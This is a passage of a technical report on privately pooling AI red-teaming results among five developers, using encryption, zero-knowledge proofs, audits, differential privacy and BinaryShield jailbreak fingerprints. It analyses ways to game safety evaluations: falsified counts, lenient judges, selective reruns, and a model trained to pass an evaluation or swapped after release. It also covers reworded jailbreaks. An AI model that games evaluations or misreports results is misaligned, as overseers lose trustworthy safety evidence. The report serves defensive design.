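| Check with *h* | 13⁶ = 6, and 6 × 1⁴ = 6 | 13² = 8, and 18 × 12³ = 8 |

The response of 13 is equivalent to 2 because powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every eleven steps. All four checks succeed, so the verifier can't tell which column E worked out backwards.

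In practice, E calculates the challenge itself by hashing its ciphertexts and first messages together with its name and the month, so it doesn't need to wait for a verifier. E can't control the result, because any change to the first messages changes the challenge. The proof then fits in one message that anyone can check. Including the name and month stops another member from copying E's submission and passing it off as its own.

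### Shorter proofs and mismatched ciphertexts

Ten encrypted digits and their proofs take up about 2 kilobytes. A Bulletproof, a more compact kind of range proof, takes up less. *zk-DEAP* (Ramanan, Haldeman and Apthorpe, 2026) combines Bulletproofs with ElGamal encryption and a jointly held key, so the members need no central server. A member takes 2.2 milliseconds to make a proof and 1.2 milliseconds to check one, and its whole submission is 924 bytes. In a five-member exchange, each member would spend about 7 milliseconds making one proof and checking four.

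The compact proof introduces a new risk because it is about a commitment, not the ciphertext. E could commit to 34, prove that 34 is in range, and attach an encryption of 100,000. E could also send a valid *v* with a malformed *u*, which would make the total impossible to decrypt. Ramanan and colleagues prevent both attacks by making the randomness in the proof depend on the ciphertext. The digit-by-digit proof doesn't have this problem because it is about the ciphertexts that the aggregator adds up.

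Ramanan and colleagues also require a proof from every key holder. Without one, A could send a false partial decryption and shift the total by any amount. The four-step proof above works here because A only has to show that it used the same key share as when the members created the key. For five members, their security analysis covers thresholds of up to three key holders. It does not cover a 4-of-5 key because two uncooperative members could block the decryption.

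Members that choose lattice encryption need different proofs, and these are less mature. *TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) explains that standard lattice proofs have slack, meaning they establish a looser limit than the prover claims to meet, and that the gap grows with the length of the data. The paper also examines LZKSA, a 2025 lattice proof system for adding up private data, and concludes that it neither hides the inputs nor reliably rejects false ones. Eight months later, Ramanan and colleagues still listed LZKSA as providing both privacy and verification. An exchange should therefore not rely on a new proof system until independent cryptographers have examined it.

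### Letting two servers check secret shares

Prio needs less computation because it avoids raising numbers to large powers. Each developer uses secret sharing to split its digits between two servers, which check the digits without recombining the shares.

The servers want to confirm that *x*(*x* − 1) = 0 for each digit *x*, which is true only for 0 and 1. For −79, the result would be −79 × −80 = 6,320. Neither server can calculate its part of this product from its own share, because multiplication mixes the two shares. The developer therefore does the multiplication, and the servers check it:

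1. The developer picks a random number *s* and draws a straight line *w* with the value *s* at position 0 and *x* at position 1.
2. It calculates the curve *p* = *w* × (*w* − 1) and gives each server a share of the line and the curve.
3. Each server works out its share of *p* at position 1, where the curve should equal *x*(*x* − 1). The two shares must add up to 0.
4. The servers pick a random position and combine their shares of *w* and *p* there. They accept the digit only if *p* = *w* × (*w* − 1) at that position too.

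The last step catches a developer that sends a false curve. Suppose E uses −79 as a digit and picks *s* = 4. At position 5, the line equals −411, so the true curve equals −411 × −412 = 169,332. The true curve fails step 3, so E has to send a different one that equals 0 at position 1. Two different curves of this kind can match at no more than two positions, and E doesn't know which of about 18 billion billion positions the servers will pick. The servers must avoid position 1, because the line's value there would reveal the digit.

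Barnes and colleagues specify a current version, Prio3, which checks all ten digits with one longer curve. By their formulas, for a count of up to 1,000, one server needs 42 numbers of eight bytes each, or 336 bytes. The other server needs only a short seed from which it generates its shares. To check the count, each server sends the other 24 bytes.

Prio3 is close to becoming an internet standard, but the process has been slow. The specification by Barnes and colleagues was in its 22nd draft in August 2026. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) defines the messages that the developers and servers would exchange. The working group had agreed on this second document by October 2026, when it reached its 20th draft, but the document was still waiting for another one that it refers to. The group had planned to submit it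 for publication in December 2023.

Prio3 is efficient, but the trust it places in its two servers makes it less suitable for a small exchange. If the servers collude, they can read every count. Barnes and colleagues also warn that either server can change the total without detection by altering its own part of the sum. The servers use a shared secret key to pick the random positions, and a developer that knew the key could craft a false submission that passes. No member should therefore run a server, so the five developers would need two outside organisations that they trust not to collude.

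TAPAS deals with a dishonest server by producing evidence of who broke the protocol. It was also 93 times as fast as Prio when each participant submitted about 262,000 numbers. Developers with a few hundred counts each would gain little from that speed, so accountability is the better reason to consider TAPAS.

### Tying the count to a log of every test

A range proof stops E from submitting −79, but E could still submit 0. The members can make this harder by requiring each developer to commit to its individual test records and prove that its count matches them.

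E can commit to all 1,000 records at once with a hash tree. It adds a random string to each record and hashes the result into a short code. It then hashes the codes together in pairs, and repeats this with the new codes until only one remains, called the root. E posts the root, which is 32 bytes long. Changing any record would change the root.

If someone later asks to see record 417, E reveals that record, its random string and the ten neighbouring codes on the path to the root. These codes take up 320 bytes. Anyone can then recalculate the root and confirm that the record was in the log from the start, while the other 999 records stay hidden.

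The simplest way to tie the count to the log is to include an encrypted verdict in each record, 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure, with a proof that it is one or the other. The aggregator multiplies all 1,000 encrypted verdicts to get E's encrypted count. E can't submit a count that differs from its log, and it doesn't need a separate range proof because 1,000 zeros and ones always add up to between 0 and 1,000. The verdicts and proofs would take about 190 kilobytes per attack category. However, a dishonest quorum of key holders could decrypt individual verdicts as well as the count.

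E can keep the verdicts hidden from the quorum by using a zk-SNARK, a short proof that a calculation of almost any kind was correct. E would prove that it knows 1,000 records that produce the posted root, and that their verdicts add up to the number in its ciphertext. To make the proof, E has to turn the calculation into a list of equations, and the work grows with the length of the list. A tree of 1,000 records takes about 2,000 hash calculations, or roughly 500,000 equations with a hash function designed for such proofs.

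*Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025), a doctoral thesis at MIT, reports that a calculation of about this size took 35 seconds to prove and a tenth of a second to check. Linking the proof to the ciphertext would require some additional computation. Smaller calculations require much less. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) describes proofs that a participant calculated its report correctly from a value it had committed to, including the random noise that protects its privacy. These proofs took between 0.10 and 0.25 seconds to make and at most 16 milliseconds to check, with about 1 kilobyte of data. Members that add noise to their own counts could use a similar proof to show that the noise was random and not chosen to lower the count.

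### Proving that a model gave the logged answers

E can also fill its log with invented answers. To rule this out, E would have to prove that its model produced them. South's method has four steps:

1. E converts its model into equations and publishes a hash of the model's weights.
2. E runs the model on the test prompts in the normal way and records the inputs and outputs.
3. For each output, E makes a zk-SNARK showing that a model with the published hash produces that output from that input.
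4. E publishes the proofs, or combines them into one proof of the overall score.

The difficulty is the cost of the third step.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check | Size of the file needed to make proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 megabytes |
| Older type of language model (LSTM) | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 4.1 gigabytes |
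| Image generator (the part that draws the image) | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 16 gigabytes |
| nanoGPT, a tiny version of a modern language model | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds | 219 gigabytes |

For a language model, one output is a single token, which is a word or part of a word. At 46 minutes per token, proving 1,000 nanoGPT answers of 200 tokens each would take almost 18 years on one machine. The work can be split among many machines, but commercial models are vastly larger than nanoGPT. South took these measurements for a 2024 paper, and researchers have since reduced the computation needed. Even so, proving every answer in a large model's red-teaming log is unrealistic for a monthly exchange.

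Besides a proof of the model's answers, red-teaming needs a judge to decide whether each answer is harmful. If the judge is another language model, E would have to prove the judge's calculation as well. E could avoid this by publishing the answers for others to judge, but some answers may be dangerous. The method also reveals the model's general architecture, which a developer may want to keep secret. The kind of zk-SNARK that South used depends on secret random numbers from an initial setup, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Many people can carry out the setup together, which is safe if at least one of them destroys their part of the secret numbers.

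South suggests two ways to reduce the burden of making proofs. A developer can give its answers immediately and make the proofs later, because saving the necessary data takes almost no extra computing. Users or auditors can also challenge a random sample of answers, so that the developer proves only those. If E has to prove 20 answers instead of 1,000, the work falls by 98%.

A delayed proof is slightly weaker because, as South acknowledges, it shows that E has a model that can produce the answer, but not that this model produced it at the time.

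### What a valid proof leaves open

Each of these proofs closes off some false submissions, but E can still mislead the others without breaking any of the mathematics.

| What E does | Why its proofs are still valid | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Submits 0 without running any tests | Zero is in range, and a log of invented failures adds up to zero | Random audits that rerun the model |
| Runs weak attacks | The log truthfully records that the attacks failed | Attacks chosen by others |
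| Leaves out bad runs before committing | The commitment covers only the records that E put in | Fixing the tests in advance |
| Uses a lenient judge | The verdicts add up correctly | A common judge, or a second judge for a random sample |

E may have commercial or legal reasons to do any of these things. It could also do some of them by accident, for example if several tests seem to have gone wrong and it reruns only those with bad-looking results.

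#### Fixing the tests in advance

Asking E to commit before it submits a count doesn't achieve much by itself, because E could run all the tests privately, look at the results and then decide which ones to log.

Small choices of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose each of 1,000 attacks on E's model has an independent 2.1% chance of success, and 21 succeed. If E repeats only those 21 and keeps the new results, fewer than one success will remain on average, although every record in the log is a genuine answer from the model. Repeating all 1,000 tests five times and submitting the best set would help E much less, leaving about 16 successes. The rules therefore mainly need to stop E from choosing among results for individual prompts.

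The members could do this by carrying out the tests in a fixed order:

1. E posts commitments to its model and its judge.
2. All five members commit to random strings, then reveal them and combine them into one random number.
3. This number determines the 1,000 test prompts and the random choices that each model makes when it writes its answers.
4. E runs the tests and posts the root of its log before a deadline, perhaps 24 hours later. Any missing record counts as a successful attack.

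E can't prepare for the prompts because it doesn't know them when it commits to its model. Rerunning a test doesn't help either, because the same prompt and random choices should give the same answer. In practice, small differences between runs on large computer systems can change an answer, so the members would need a rule for answers that don't match exactly.

E could still commit to a model it doesn't intend to release. South compares this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, because a company could report results for a version trained to be safe and then give customers a more capable version without that training. Random challenges after release would help, because E would have to prove that the model its customers use has the hash it published.

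#### Attacks chosen by others

If a shared program generates the prompts, E can't choose weak ones, and all five developers face attacks of the same difficulty. But the program can contain only attacks that every member is willing to share, and developers will learn to defend against those first. South notes that a model trained to do well on a particular evaluation would pass every cryptographic check. The members could make the test harder by having their own red teams attack each other's models, but this would reveal each team's best methods to the developers it attacks.

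*SeCTIS* (Arikkat, Cihangiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework for sharing information about cyberattacks, in which organisations train a model together to recognise malicious network traffic. In each round, randomly chosen members act as validators and use their own data to test every contribution. Each validator then makes a zero-knowledge proof that it tested every contribution on the same data in the same order, so it can't give its allies easier tests than its rivals.

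Members whose models give unusual answers lose reputation, and the system leaves out the lowest-ranked 30%. In a trial with ten organisations, three mislabelled half of their examples of one kind of traffic. The shared model's error rate for that traffic rose from 8.9% to 13.1%, and the reputation system brought it back down to 9.1%. The system still worked when three of the ten validators colluded with the bad contributors. But when an organisation mislabelled only 10% or 20% of the examples, its reputation barely differed from the others'.

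Each proof took 83 seconds to make on a laptop and 12 seconds to check, even though the model had only two small hidden layers. The design also needs a large majority of the validators to be honest. Arikkat and colleagues use a rule under which a group of five validators could tolerate only one dishonest member.

AI developers could adopt the random choice of testers, but not the rest of the design. The validators download every model they test, whereas AI developers would at most offer access through a private interface. Scoring members by how close their results are to the average would also be a mistake. D's rate of 5.5% is far above the others', so this scoring would penalise D for reporting honestly.

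#### Auditing a random sample

An auditor can check a random sample of the records instead of all of them. Suppose E had 21 successful attacks but marks 20 of them as failures and submits a count of 1. After E posts the root of its log, the members use a new joint random number to choose 100 of the 1,000 records. E must open these for the auditor, who checks whether each verdict is right.

The chance that a sample of 100 contains none of the 20 false verdicts is (900 × 899 × … × 881) ÷ (1,000 × 999 × … × 981), or about 12%. The audit therefore has about an 88% chance of catching E, if the auditor always recognises a false verdict.

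| False verdicts among 1,000 records | Audit of 50 | Audit of 100 | Audit of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 67% |
| 20 | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 50 | 93% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

An audit of 100 records would almost certainly catch D if it hid 50 of its 55 successes. A developer that hides only five has a better than even chance of escaping detection in any one month, but if it does so six months in a row, there is a 96% chance that at least one audit catches it. The auditor will usually find only one or two false verdicts, so the penalty for a single one has to be large enough for the audits to matter.

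The 88% chance of catching E depends on how accurately the auditor judges the answers. It would fall to about 80% if the auditor used an automated judge that missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks, as FAR.AI's did. The auditor also has to distinguish a deliberately false verdict from an honest mistake. E's judge will sometimes miss a harmful answer, so one wrong verdict among 100 is weak evidence of cheating unless the members have agreed on how many errors to allow.

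E could falsify the answers as well as the verdicts. If it replaced 20 harmful answers with polite refusals, every verdict would match its answer, and an auditor who only read the records would find nothing wrong. To catch this, the auditor has to rerun the prompts on the committed model and compare the answers, or E has to prove that the model produced the recorded ones. With nanoGPT, proving 100 answers of 200 tokens each would still take almost two years on one machine. Giving the auditor access to the model takes far less computation, but E then has to trust the auditor with an unreleased model.

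Audits also undo some of the secrecy that encryption provides. The auditor sees 100 prompts and answers from each developer every month, including some that work as exploits. That adds up to 6,000 records a year across the five developers. The risk would be smaller if the auditor checked the records on E's premises and took no copies.

#### Certificates from enclaves

The enclave certificate that would stop D from changing its 55 to a 5 could also replace many of these proofs, as long as the certified program chose the prompts, ran the model, judged the answers and encrypted the count. Barnes and colleagues similarly suggest that Prio3 may reasonably leave out the proofs about inputs if every participant's software runs in protected hardware.

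A certificate doesn't show how many times E ran the program. E could run it repeatedly and submit the certificate with the lowest count, unless the random choices are fixed in advance. The members could also detect repeat runs by issuing a one-time code for each month's test and having the program contact a shared server before it starts.

The largest models don't fit in current enclaves, so the members could start by putting only the judge in an enclave. E would run its own model and send the answers to the enclave, which would certify which version of the judge it ran and add up the verdicts. This would prevent E from using a lenient judge or changing a verdict, with much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. E could still send invented answers, so the auditor would have to rerun a sample on the model.

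## What the published totals still reveal

Neither encryption nor zero-knowledge proofs limit what people can work out from the published total. AI developers are especially exposed because only a few companies build frontier models, and each knows who the others are.

### Subtracting known counts

| Who does the subtraction | What they subtract from 125 | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| D | Its own 55 | The other four had 70 successes in 4,000 attempts |
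| A, B and E | Their combined 63 | C and D had 62 between them, so D had at most 62 |
| A, B, C and D | Their combined 104 | E had exactly 21 |
| Anyone, if E leaves and the other counts stay the same | The next total, 104 | E had exactly 21 |

D's subtraction is harmless because D joined to compare its own rate with everyone else's. The other three subtractions attack a member's privacy, and A to D don't have to conspire to carry out theirs. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* by Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a financial adviser who works for three of the four companies behind a published total and can therefore calculate the fourth company's figure. An outside red-teaming firm with A to D as clients could calculate E's figure in the same way.

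A total is also an upper limit on every count in it. If the five developers had only three successes between them, everyone would know that no developer had more than three. A total of zero would reveal that all five counts were zero.

Subtracting the total after E leaves from the total before gives only an estimate of E's count, because the other four counts will usually change a little from one month to the next. Two overlapping totals from the same month can give an exact count. If the exchange publishes one total for all models and another for released models only, and E is the only member with an unreleased model, the difference between the totals is that model's count.

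An organisation can also reveal information just by taking part. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (Kotevska, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a laboratory, a university, a hospital and a company train a model together. Encryption hides the hospital's contribution, but a partner could use the timing of each round to infer when the hospital took part. The five developers can all see who posted a ciphertext and read its labels, so they wouldn't need to infer this. If E submits a row labelled "before release", its rivals learn that it has an unreleased model.

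Members could hide which tests they ran by filling in every row each month, encrypting the number of attempts as well as the successes, and entering zeros for tests they didn't run. Each member could also encrypt a 1 or a 0 for whether it ran each test. Before decrypting a row's results, the key holders could decrypt the sum of these values to learn how many members had run the test, but not which ones.

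### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy protects each entry even from someone who knows all the others. Let *x* be the full set of inputs and *x*′ the same set with one entry changed. A calculation *M* that includes some randomness is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *V* of possible results:

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *V*] ≤ *e*ᵋ × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *V*]

Changing one entry can make any result at most *e*ᵋ times as likely, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, which means that an observer who thought two values of an entry equally likely could become at most 73% confident in one of them after seeing the result.

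The standard way to do this for a sum is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away symmetrically on both sides. The scale of the noise, λ, is the largest change that one entry can make to the sum, divided by ε. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × λ, and the chance of an error larger than *k* × λ in either direction is *e*⁻ᵏ.

### Hiding one test or one developer

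The result depends on what the members count as an entry. If an entry is one test record, changing it from a failure to a success changes the total by 1. At ε = 1, λ is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. The published total will be between 122 and 128 about 95% of the time, so the pooled rate will be between 2.44% and 2.56%, and the noise barely affects its usefulness.

However, this noise does little to hide a developer's count. If A to D subtract their 104 from the noisy total, they will usually get a figure between 18 and 24 for E. The formal guarantee is also weak here. It limits how much one record can change the probability of any published total to a factor of 2.7, but the difference between 21 successes and none is 21 records, which raises the limit to *e*²¹, or about 1.3 billion. Kotevska and colleagues make the general point that a guarantee for single records becomes too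 weak to be useful when it has to cover everything an institution contributes.

If an entry is a developer's whole count, changing it can move the total by up to 1,000. At ε = 1, λ is then 1,000 and the standard deviation of the noise is about 1,414, more than eleven times the true total of 125. The published figure would be below zero 44% of the time.

A larger group would solve the problem, because the noise stays the same size while the total grows. If developers averaged 25 successes each, the group would need about 570 of them for the standard deviation of the noise to be a tenth of the total. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* lists the greater effect of noise on small groups as one of the hazards of differential privacy.

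The members could also publish a figure that one developer can't change as much. They could cap each count at 100, or count the developers whose success rate is above 2%. In the example, three developers are above 2%: B, D and E.

| What the noise hides | Published figure | Most that one entry can change it | Standard deviation at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test record | 125 successes | 1 | 1.4 |
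| One developer's count, capped at 100 | 125 successes | 100 | 141 |
| One developer's whole count | 125 successes | 1,000 | 1,414 |
| Whether one developer is above 2% | 3 developers | 1 | 1.4 |

The cap doesn't help enough, and it would hide a disastrous result, because a developer with 400 successes would count as having 100. Counting developers works better, but an error of one or two is large when the answer can only be between 0 and 5. Without encryption, each developer would have to randomise its own yes or no before sending it, a method called randomised response, and the standard deviation would be about 2.1 at best. Encryption makes the answer more accurate, but not accurate enough for a group of five.

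### Who adds the noise

Anyone who knows the noise can subtract it, so the aggregator shouldn't add it alone unless the members trust it not to share what it knows. *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (Beimel, Nissim and Omri, 2011) describes a protocol in which each party adds noise to its own number before encrypting it, and the parties jointly decrypt the noisy sum. If half of the parties collude, they can remove their own noise, but half of the total variance (the square of the standard deviation) remains.

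If four of the five members colluded, only a fifth of the noise variance would still protect the remaining member. To keep the full protection, each member would have to add as much noise as the whole group needs. The standard deviation of the noise in the published total would then be √5 times as large, or about 3.2 for hiding single test records, which is still small compared with 125.

*Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection and Availability* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of adding noise only after encrypted calculation. It simulated 100 people training a model to recognise handwritten characters. Each of the 500 training rounds combined updates from five people chosen at random. In one version, those five added noise to their own updates in every round. In the other, all training was encrypted,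 and the server added noise only to the final model.

With the higher of two noise levels, the encrypted version had a test loss of 1.09, compared with 2.37 for the other version (lower is better). It was also more private, with an estimated ε of 4.32 instead of 7.26. One reason is that when participants in a group of five add their own noise, four colluders can remove everything except the fifth person's update and noise. When the server instead adds noise once to the encrypted average, the noise hiding that person's contribution has five times the variance, even though the published result is equally noisy.

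The study doesn't show that five companies could get the same protection. Each participant was one person with a small set of handwriting samples, and the server had to be honest. Yıldırım and colleagues estimated ε by attacking the models, so a better attack could reveal more. They ran the main experiments without encryption, then used a simulation to check that encryption would hardly affect the results.

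### A privacy budget across rounds

If the members publish several results from the same data, the sum of the results' ε values is an upper limit on the combined privacy loss. A privacy budget caps this sum.

For single test records, the budget resets each month because each record belongs to only one month, but the members have to divide it among the tables they publish that month. If they publish one table by attack category, another by severity and a third by model stage, each record appears in all three. Keeping the combined ε at 1 then means giving each table a third of the budget, which triples the standard deviation of each figure to about 4.2, a lot of noise for a cell with only five or ten successes.

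When the guarantee protects whole developers, the privacy budget doesn't reset each month, because the same companies keep contributing. Twelve monthly totals at ε = 1 give a combined ε of 12. To keep the combined ε for the year at 1, the standard deviation of the noise in each total would have to rise from 1,414 to about 17,000.

This sum is a worst-case limit, and the actual loss can be smaller. At the lower noise level in the handwriting experiment, the estimated ε was 6.02 when the server released only the final model and 8.43 when it released a noisy copy after each of the 500 rounds, so more releases still meant less privacy. The members should also avoid publishing the same total twice with fresh noise, because anyone could average the two versions to cancel out some of the noise.

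### Withholding or blurring totals

Noise can't hide a developer's entire contribution in such a small group, so the members need other rules about what to publish. Statistical offices and competition authorities already use several such rules.

#### Minimum group sizes

Statistical offices usually require at least three contributors to a total, because with only two, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. If three contributors might pool their figures, the handbook's rule raises the minimum to five. If four might, the minimum is six, which five developers cannot meet.

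A minimum of five members would at least stop the subtraction after E leaves, because the exchange wouldn't publish a total for the remaining four. But one absent member would then prevent publication for everyone.

The US Justice Department recently proposed rules for another small group of rivals after suing Agri Stats, a company that collects data from competing meat processors and sends them detailed reports. According to the complaint, printed in the Federal Register as *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), processors watched the lists of participants closely. When the pork producer Seaboard temporarily dropped out in 2017, an executive at its rival Smithfield wrote to ask when it would return.

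The settlement proposed in May 2026 would ban participant lists and company rankings. In reports that cover at least half of US sales in a segment, each total would need data from at least three processors, with no more than 70% from any one. The law firm WSGR compares this with older US guidance, withdrawn in 2023, which required five participants and allowed each to supply at most 25% of the data. The five AI developers would meet the proposed standard. Under the older guidance, each developer's 20% share of the attempts would be acceptable, but D's 44% share of the successes would exceed the limit.

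These rules aim to stop companies from coordinating prices, so meeting them doesn't guarantee privacy. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny on Information Exchanges*, Doha Mekki, then a senior Justice Department official, warned that an exchange with five participants can still harm competition, especially if they hold a large share of the market.

#### Suppressing small cells

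If only two members tested a rare attack, the exchange can leave that cell of the table blank, but it must also make sure that nobody can work out the missing figure by subtraction. In the handbook's example, an industry has a total output of €56,600 million. If two of its three subsectors produced €47,600 million and €8,002 million, the suppressed figure must be €998 million. The publisher therefore has to suppress a second cell or leave out the total. Rare attacks would disappear from the table first, although developers may have the most to learn from one another about them.

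A cell with five contributors can also be unsafe if one or two of them dominate it. Suppose D had 55 successes, B had 30 and the other three had one each, for a total of 88. B could subtract its 30 and conclude that D had at most 58, which is only 5% too high. The handbook recommends the *p*% rule, under which a publisher withholds a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contribution to within *p*%.

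This rule is hard to use in an encrypted exchange because someone has to compare the individual counts, which nobody is supposed to see. The handbook also requires publishers to keep the value of *p* secret, but the members would choose it themselves. The members could check the rule with a more complex encrypted calculation, but B could still infer from a blank cell that one developer probably had most of the successes.

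#### Coarse bands

The exchange could publish only that the pooled rate is between 2% and 5%, or 100 to 250 successes in total. Together, A to D would know only that E had at most 146 successes. D would learn that the other four had a combined rate between about 1.1% and 4.9%, so it could still see that its own 5.5% was higher. But nobody would notice a rise in the pooled rate from 2.1% to 4.9%, because both figures are in the same band.

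The Agri Stats settlement would allow averages for each quarter of the participants if each average covers at least three plants. An equivalent rule for AI developers would need at least 12 companies.

#### Yes-or-no answers

A yes-or-no answer to an agreed question, such as whether the pooled rate is above 2%, reveals even less. A to D would learn nothing from a yes, because their own 104 successes already exceed the threshold of 100. The members must fix the thresholds in advance, since 13 well-chosen questions can identify any total between 0 and 5,000.

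One such answer can protect a whole developer at ε = 1 if the system randomly gives the wrong answer 27% of the time. This is much better than comparing the threshold with a total with a standard deviation of 1,414, which would give the right answer only 51% of the time. But a warning that is wrong more than one month in four is a poor basis for action. The system also has to compare the total with the threshold and randomise the answer before anyone decrypts it, and ElGamal encryption can't do this because it only supports addition.

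#### Fewer and later releases

Publishing every three months instead of every month gives outsiders fewer totals to compare. Under the Agri Stats settlement, data would have to be at least 45 days old on average, so February's figures couldn't appear before April. A delay gives member AI developers time to fix a weakness before others hear about it, but D also finds out later that its rate is unusually high. Mekki warned that AI can make older data more valuable to competitors, so waiting may offer less protection than it once did.

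#### Contracts against inference

The members can promise not to combine their counts or try to work out anyone else's. The Agri Stats settlement would let the company prohibit customers from "de-identifying" its reports, which presumably means working out who contributed which figures. With such a promise, the members could still publish the exact total. But a member could break the promise by subtracting the counts it knows from the total, which would leave no evidence, and it doesn't bind outsiders who read a public total.

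Five developers would probably do best to publish a single total with enough noise to hide individual tests, publish nothing when a member is missing, and sign a contract that forbids members from inferring each other's results. These measures would not stop four determined members from estimating the fifth's count to within a few successes, so a developer should join only if it could tolerate the other four learning its approximate count.

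## Finding attacks that several developers have seen

Totals can't show whether two developers have seen the same attack, so D has to compare individual attacks with its competitors, preferably without sending them working prompts. If two developers see the same attack in the same month, it is probably circulating, and each has reason to talk to the other.

### Why an ordinary hash fails

Antivirus companies have exchanged hashes of malicious files for decades. An AI developer could do the same with attack prompts, hashing each one into a short code and asking whether other developers have the same code.

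This works badly for prompts because changing a single word produces an unrelated code. Attackers constantly reword jailbreaks, and even the same jailbreak used with two different harmful requests produces two different texts.

A hash also doesn't protect a prompt that someone can guess. Many jailbreaks come from public collections, so C could hash a million known prompts in a few seconds and look for D's codes among the results. The random string that protects a commitment from guessing doesn't help here, because C and D would add different strings to the same prompt, so their codes wouldn't match.

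### How BinaryShield makes a fingerprint

Microsoft researchers built BinaryShield to recognise reworded attacks. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, describe five steps:

1. **Remove personal data.** Software replaces names, account numbers and similar details with placeholders such as "[PERSON]".
2. **Embed the text.** An embedding model turns the prompt into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
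3. **Reduce each number to one bit.** Positive numbers become 1 and all others become 0.
4. **Flip some bits at random.** The system keeps each bit with probability *e*ᵅ ÷ (*e*ᵅ + 1) and flips it otherwise. At α = 2, it flips about 12% of the bits, or 92 of 768.
5. **Compare fingerprints.** Two prompts match if their fingerprints differ in fewer bits than a chosen threshold.

Here is an invented example with eight numbers instead of 768:

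| Step | D's prompt | C's reworded version |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.12, −0.40, 0.03, −0.08, 0.51, 0.22, −0.17, −0.02 | 0.15, −0.35, 0.05, 0.02, 0.47, 0.19, −0.21, −0.05 |
| Bits | 10101100 | 10111100 |
| After random flipping | 10001100 | 10111100 |

The final fingerprints differ in two bits, one because of the rewording and one because of a random flip. Fingerprints of unrelated prompts would differ in about four of the eight bits.

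At full length, unrelated fingerprints differ in about 384 bits. Two fingerprints of the same prompt, with their bits flipped separately, differ in about 161 bits at α = 2, so a somewhat reworded prompt can still be matched. For prompts with ten changed words, the best threshold was 276 bits.

Microsoft runs several AI services whose privacy rules prevent them from sharing users' prompts with one another. With BinaryShield, a service that detects an attack would send the attack's fingerprint to the others, which would search their own logs and report only how many matches they found. Gill and colleagues also suggest that a cloud provider could use BinaryShield to compare attacks on different customers. In both cases one company runs the whole system, whereas an exchange among AI developers would send the fingerprints to competitors. The paper also assumes that attackers never see the fingerprints.

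### How well it recognises reworded attacks

Gill and colleagues took real jailbreaks from an existing dataset and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to disguise them. In the easier versions, GPT-4o replaced one to 20 words with synonyms. In the hardest, it paraphrased the whole prompt. The researchers tested whether BinaryShield could distinguish pairs containing an attack and its disguised version from an equal number of pairs of unrelated harmless prompts. They compared it with SimHash, an older method that gives similar codes to texts with similar wording.

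They scored both systems by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported matches that are real) with recall (the share of real matches that the system finds). A perfect score is 1. With up to ten changed words, both systems were almost perfect. On full paraphrases, BinaryShield scored 0.94 at α = 2, while SimHash scored 0.77. More random flipping lowered BinaryShield's score:

| α | Average number of bits flipped, out of 768 | F1 on paraphrases |
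|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 336 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 140 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 92 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 36 | 0.95 |

The score of 0.65 is useless in practice, since a system that called every pair a match would get 0.67. Even the system that scored 0.94 would produce many false matches in a large log. BinaryShield's precision was 92% and its recall 95%, which implies that it wrongly matched about 8% of the unrelated pairs. If D sent a fingerprint to a developer with 1,000 unrelated prompts in its log, there would be about 80 false matches at the same threshold.

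Ranking the candidates works better than accepting everything below a threshold. In a second test, the team hid the attacks in a collection of ordinary user prompts and searched for each one's counterpart. BinaryShield ranked the right prompt first 81.1% of the time in a collection of 10,000 prompts and 79.2% of the time in one of 100,000. In the larger collection, the right prompt was in the top five 92.9% of the time. Full embeddings, which offer no privacy, ranked it first 85.3% of the time. This test used a larger embedding model, and the storage figures imply fingerprints of about 3,000 bits, so 768-bit fingerprints might do worse.

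Neither test shows whether BinaryShield can recognise the same trick in different prompts. An embedding represents the meaning of a whole prompt, including the harmful request, so BinaryShield might match two prompts that use different tricks because both ask for malware. It might also fail to match two prompts that use the same trick if one asks for malware and the other asks about poisons. The unrelated pairs in the first test were all harmless prompts, so the test didn't measure how often BinaryShield confuses one jailbreak with another. All the prompts were in English.

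### What a fingerprint gives away

The random flipping provides differential privacy, with a privacy loss of α for each bit. Losses add up, so at α = 2 the limit for a whole fingerprint is 768 × 2 = 1,536. A given fingerprint could therefore be up to *e*¹⁵³⁶ times (a 668-digit number) as likely to come from one prompt as from another. This worst case applies to prompts whose fingerprints differ in every bit before flipping, but even a five-bit difference can produce a factor of about 22,000. Reducing the limit for the whole fingerprint to 1 would require flipping 49.97% of the bits, which is too many for matching to work.

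C can also still test guesses by calculating the 768 bits for a public jailbreak, without flipping any, and comparing them with D's fingerprint. About 92 bits differ if the guess is right and about 384 if it is an unrelated prompt, so C could hardly confuse the two. Flipping more bits would make both guesses harder to test and genuine matches harder to find.

D must also avoid fingerprinting the same prompt repeatedly with fresh flips. With five such fingerprints, C could take a majority vote on each bit and get only about 11 bits wrong.

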